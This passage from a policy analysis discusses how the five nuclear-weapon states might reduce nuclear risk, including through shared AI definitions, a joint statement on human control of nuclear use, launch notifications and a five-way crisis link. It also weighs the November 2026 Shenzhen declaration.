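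The conference failed mainly over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not submit the document for adoption, so its passages on crisis communications have no formal standing. The next review conference is not until 2031.

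The five traditionally issue a joint statement for these conferences, but neither the UN's account nor Flatoff and Kimball's mentions one in 2026. Britain and France did join 48 other states in the *Joint Statement on Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Conflict* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. On 21 May, Britain, France and the United States urged all five to begin talks on strategic stability and adopt "concrete risk reduction measures". China had already rejected an American proposal for such talks.

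### The Normandy P5 Initiative

Experts had begun to discuss AI unofficially several years earlier. The Normandy P5 Initiative brought together specialists from all five countries, including former officials, military officers and AI researchers. The Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy ran the initiative, holding four roundtables between 2022 and 2024 and several online meetings. The organisers wrote the summaries themselves and stressed that these were not consensus documents, so they record the ideas that found support but do not bind any participant.

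At an online meeting in June 2024, the experts noted that the five governments had been unable to agree even on a general declaration that humans should remain responsible for decisions on nuclear use. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) attributes official caution about the subject to secrecy, competition, a belief that the technology was immature, and denial that it posed any risk. The experts still thought a joint declaration was achievable if the governments kept it apart from their other disputes, and they saw the P5 Process as the obvious place for talks.

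The final roundtable met in Geneva in December 2024, soon after Xi and Biden made their promise on human control. The experts wanted humans always to decide on nuclear use, and they wanted more work on what makes human judgement meaningful. They also suggested adding AI terms to the official glossary, creating a fast way to communicate if an AI system malfunctioned, and holding regular meetings of senior officers and diplomats. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) also includes a much stricter recommendation that armed forces should not use neural networks in any military system. Most modern AI, including image recognition, is based on neural networks, so none of the five states is likely to give them up.

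The Future of Life Institute's framework, which drew on the same meetings, is more practical on this point. It would allow warning systems to use probabilistic AI if officers have another source to compare it with. It also suggests backup algorithms trained on different data. The institute campaigns for tighter controls on AI and helped fund the meetings, so the framework is partly its own view. None of the five governments is publicly known to have adopted it.

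The meetings are weak evidence of what governments would accept, since the experts did not have to answer to their own armed forces for any concession. They do suggest that AI in nuclear command is not too secret to discuss, because specialists from all five countries discussed it without revealing how any particular system worked.

### Where the five governments stand

China's main answer to proposals for reducing nuclear risk is no first use. Its 2025 white paper proposed that all five states adopt this policy, and China again called for an agreement on it at the UN in October 2026, according to PressAfrik's *Désarmement nucléaire*. The other four have declined to rule out using nuclear weapons first. Countryman adds that China has circulated a paper on the idea but has not discussed it in substance with them.

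The no-first-use treaty China has proposed would do less to prevent accidental nuclear war than it appears to. If all five states believed each other's promises, officers would have better grounds for doubting a sudden alarm. But a leader who responded to a false alarm would think the other side had already fired, and so would not believe the response broke the treaty. The treaty would therefore depend on accurate warning and good communication, so it is no reason to postpone work on them.

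The Chinese commentary in the European Leadership Network series calls disarmament the most effective way to reduce risk. Shah reports that Russia resists new measures. The United States wants wider talks that would cover China's growing arsenal. Britain and France support those talks but are reluctant to discuss limits on their own weapons outside the P5 Process. Given these differences, the five states are more likely to start with small practical steps than with a treaty.

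### Shared definitions and better doctrine talks

Adding AI terms to the glossary would be the easiest step for the five states. China has led the glossary work since the beginning, and the other four have taken part throughout. None has proposed AI terms or publicly rejected them.

The five states should define functions before technologies, because "neural network" may matter less in five years, while "decision support" will still matter. Useful entries would include human control, early warning, AI incident and loss of communication. For "human control", each government could say whether it means a human "in the loop" or only "on the loop". If the five could not agree on one meaning, five definitions would be more useful than a compromise that hid the difference. Shah also proposes that each state provide official translations of changes to its nuclear doctrine, which would require little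 beyond funding for translators.

Adding AI to the doctrine talks would be harder because governments would have to explain how they might behave. All five states have already taken part in these talks, and China has praised them. Britain supported them when it was coordinator but was wary of a longer agenda. France values their confidentiality. Neither Russia nor the United States has publicly asked to put AI on the agenda or objected to including it.

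Shah suggests that each state present its understanding of another's doctrine, and that the other then say what is right and wrong in it. On AI, a Chinese official might explain what he thinks the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy means for American nuclear forces. An American official could reply that the United States does not let software order a launch, or admit that a particular question is not settled. The five could test their understanding further by discussing what each would do in an invented crisis where its warning software reported one missile but its radars detected nothing. They could do this without revealing how sensitive any radar is.

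Delegations would need engineers as well as diplomats, because a diplomat who is unsure what a model can do will tend to read a prepared statement. Shah recommends including technologists and perhaps setting up a working group. The main risk is that officials give misleading answers, but a false answer about doctrine is harder to maintain when other delegations can ask follow-up questions every few months.

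### A common statement on human control

Each of the five states has said, in different words, that humans will remain responsible for nuclear use. A sentence agreed by all five would put Russia's promise alongside the others and give them the same text to quote. The narrowest version would say only that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Britain, France and the United States jointly made a broader promise in 2022, so they would have to accept a shorter one as a minimum, not a replacement. China accepted almost exactly the narrow wording in its 2024 statement with the United States. If Russia did oppose the wording at the Review Conference, it is probably the hardest to persuade. American support is also less certain than the country's record suggests, because the Trump administration, although it has kept the nuclear promise, declined to sign the most recent broad text on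 military AI.

Other countries continue to press for such a promise. At a UN conference in early December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states, including the five, boycotted the conference.

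The Future of Life Institute describes two routes to a joint declaration. Officials could work on AI first and send their leaders a text, or the leaders could issue a short statement and tell officials to work out the details. The second route looks more promising because officials have lacked instructions to go beyond describing risks. But leaders would still need someone to draft the statement. The January 2022 statement came out of a meeting of principals the month before, so another meeting at that level would be a sensible start.

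### Launch notices among all five

Launch notification would be the first of these steps to require regular action. Five states form ten pairs, and most of them already have some arrangement:

| Pairs | Notice of ballistic missile launches |
|---|---|
| US–Russia | Required by their 1988 agreement |
| China–Russia | Required by their 2009 agreement |
| Britain and France with each other, the United States and Russia (five pairs) | Voluntary, through the Hague Code of Conduct |
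| China with the United States, Britain and France (three pairs) | No agreement |

Under the Hague Code, a political commitment from 2002, members promise to announce ballistic missile and space rocket launches. China is the only one of the five that has not joined. A five-way agreement would therefore mostly fill the three gaps involving China, and it would also strengthen the voluntary commitments to give notice.

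China has rejected calls for new notification agreements, but it notified the United States and some other countries before its long-range missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) treats these notices as a sign that Beijing sees value in them. This is encouraging, but voluntary notice lets China choose whom to tell and how far in advance. Russia has generally resisted new measures, but a notification agreement would add little to what it has already promised. The change would also be small for the United States, Britain and France, and the latter two could join easily.

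The five states could copy the 1988 rule of a day's notice of missile launches, with each state sending one message to the other four. A standard electronic format would let warning centres load the notice into their software and display it to radar crews, which would address the failure of January 1995. The software should not automatically dismiss a launch that matches a notice, because an attacker could announce a strike as a test. It should show the match to an officer and keep tracking the missile.

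China may worry that launch notices would expose its testing programme. They would reveal some information about timing, but foreign satellites can detect the launches anyway, and the notices would not reveal how many warheads China has or where it hides its mobile missiles. China's stronger objection is political. It argues that the two largest nuclear powers should disarm first, but notifying others of its tests would not weaken that argument.

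### A five-way crisis link

A shared crisis link would be the hardest of these steps because all five would have to trust the same equipment and agree on who may use it. Shah notes that the five have uneven bilateral links and no multilateral mechanism. He calls the American and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff have never lost contact, the best model.

The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China establish a similar centre, and says such centres would also be useful in Britain and France. It notes that on 11 September 2001 Washington used the American-Russian link to reassure Moscow that the United States was not raising its defences against Russia. National centres would be a practical first step, since each government would own its equipment and could connect to one partner at a time.

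No government is publicly known to have endorsed a five-way link. The United States and Russia already have their centres, but Russia's reluctance about new measures would extend to such a link. Britain and France could gain most, because neither has a known crisis line to Beijing. China's position may be changing. At Shenzhen in November, Xi raised the idea of mechanisms for communication and for preventing and managing crises, according to Lebanon24's summary of an analysis in Responsible Statecraft.

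A shared link would be most useful when a government does not know which of the others to ask. Suppose Russian engineers find an unfamiliar AI agent in a military network, and it had passed through servers in three countries. With separate lines, Moscow would have to contact Washington, London, Paris and Beijing in turn, and would not know whether each had received the same question. A shared link could send the same question to all four and record their answers.

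But Russia would then be telling four other governments that someone had entered its network. It would probably stay silent unless it could choose who received each message. The link should therefore carry private messages between two states as well as messages to everyone, and states should never need consensus to send an urgent message.

The five states could start by following Shah's suggestion to map their existing channels and compare how they maintain them. They could also test whether a message received in one capital reaches a military commander. If they found these channels too fragile, they could then build CATALINK, the shared system described earlier.

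### The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026

China, Russia and the United States issued a declaration at Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, which Xinhua published. In it, Xi, Putin and Trump repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The declaration does not mention AI, Britain, France or the P5 Process.

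The promise has no date, agenda or named negotiators. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three would continue to coordinate at working level. The leaders did not agree to set up the crisis mechanisms Xi had raised.

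China's participation is the most significant part. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals deeply before China joins arms control talks. He may have left it out only for the occasion. Trump said that morning that Chinese officials still ask whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons. By the January 2026 estimates, that cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times China's stockpile.

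The United States, Russia and China also have little recent practice in discussing strategic risk. The United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine. American and Chinese officials held one meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then refused to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Officials from the two countries have met quietly in 2026 to discuss the American accusation that China has tested nuclear weapons.

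### Whether Shenzhen revives or replaces five-way work

Officials in the P5 Process have lacked instructions to do more than describe risks. The leaders of the United States, Russia and China have now publicly promised to discuss reducing them, which is the first reason to revive the process. These three countries hold about 95% of the five states' warheads. They could also settle the most useful practical measure, an American-Chinese agreement on launch notification, which would close the largest gap in notification. Britain and France could then join with little difficulty.

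Russia has its own reason to include Britain and France. It has long wanted their weapons covered by any multilateral arms control, and it would be odd to drop this demand just as France plans to enlarge its arsenal. If Trump later wants an agreement on numbers, Russia and China may both refuse to ignore the British and French arsenals.

Senior officials have limited time, and a new forum with presidential backing may take attention that the P5 Process needs. Wang Yi described the summit as a "new paradigm" for relations among China, Russia and the United States. Xi called the three countries the "main victors" of the Second World War, which leaves out Britain and France. Arsenal size does not explain their absence, because together they have about 595 warheads, close to China's 620.

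A three-way forum would also exclude Britain and France, the two governments that have most consistently supported written principles on military AI. It would not address the lack of crisis communication lines between Beijing and London or Paris. The European Council on Foreign Relations adds that Europeans fear Washington might make concessions to Russia over Ukraine in exchange for arms control. If so, Britain and France would have reason to distrust even a sound agreement from this forum.

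China, Russia and the United States had announced no three-way meeting by early December, so neither case has been proved. The P5 Process will probably continue, since it has survived a war and several changes of government and requires few resources. It could still lose importance if the three countries kept their substantive proposals for their own talks and brought only prepared statements to the P5.

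The United States, Russia and China could reduce this danger by opening any notification agreement to Britain and France from the start and by briefing them after each session. France, as coordinator, could invite the P5 principals to meet for the first time since 2021 and put AI on the agenda. This meeting would not compete with the Shenzhen dialogue, since the three leaders left AI out of that dialogue.
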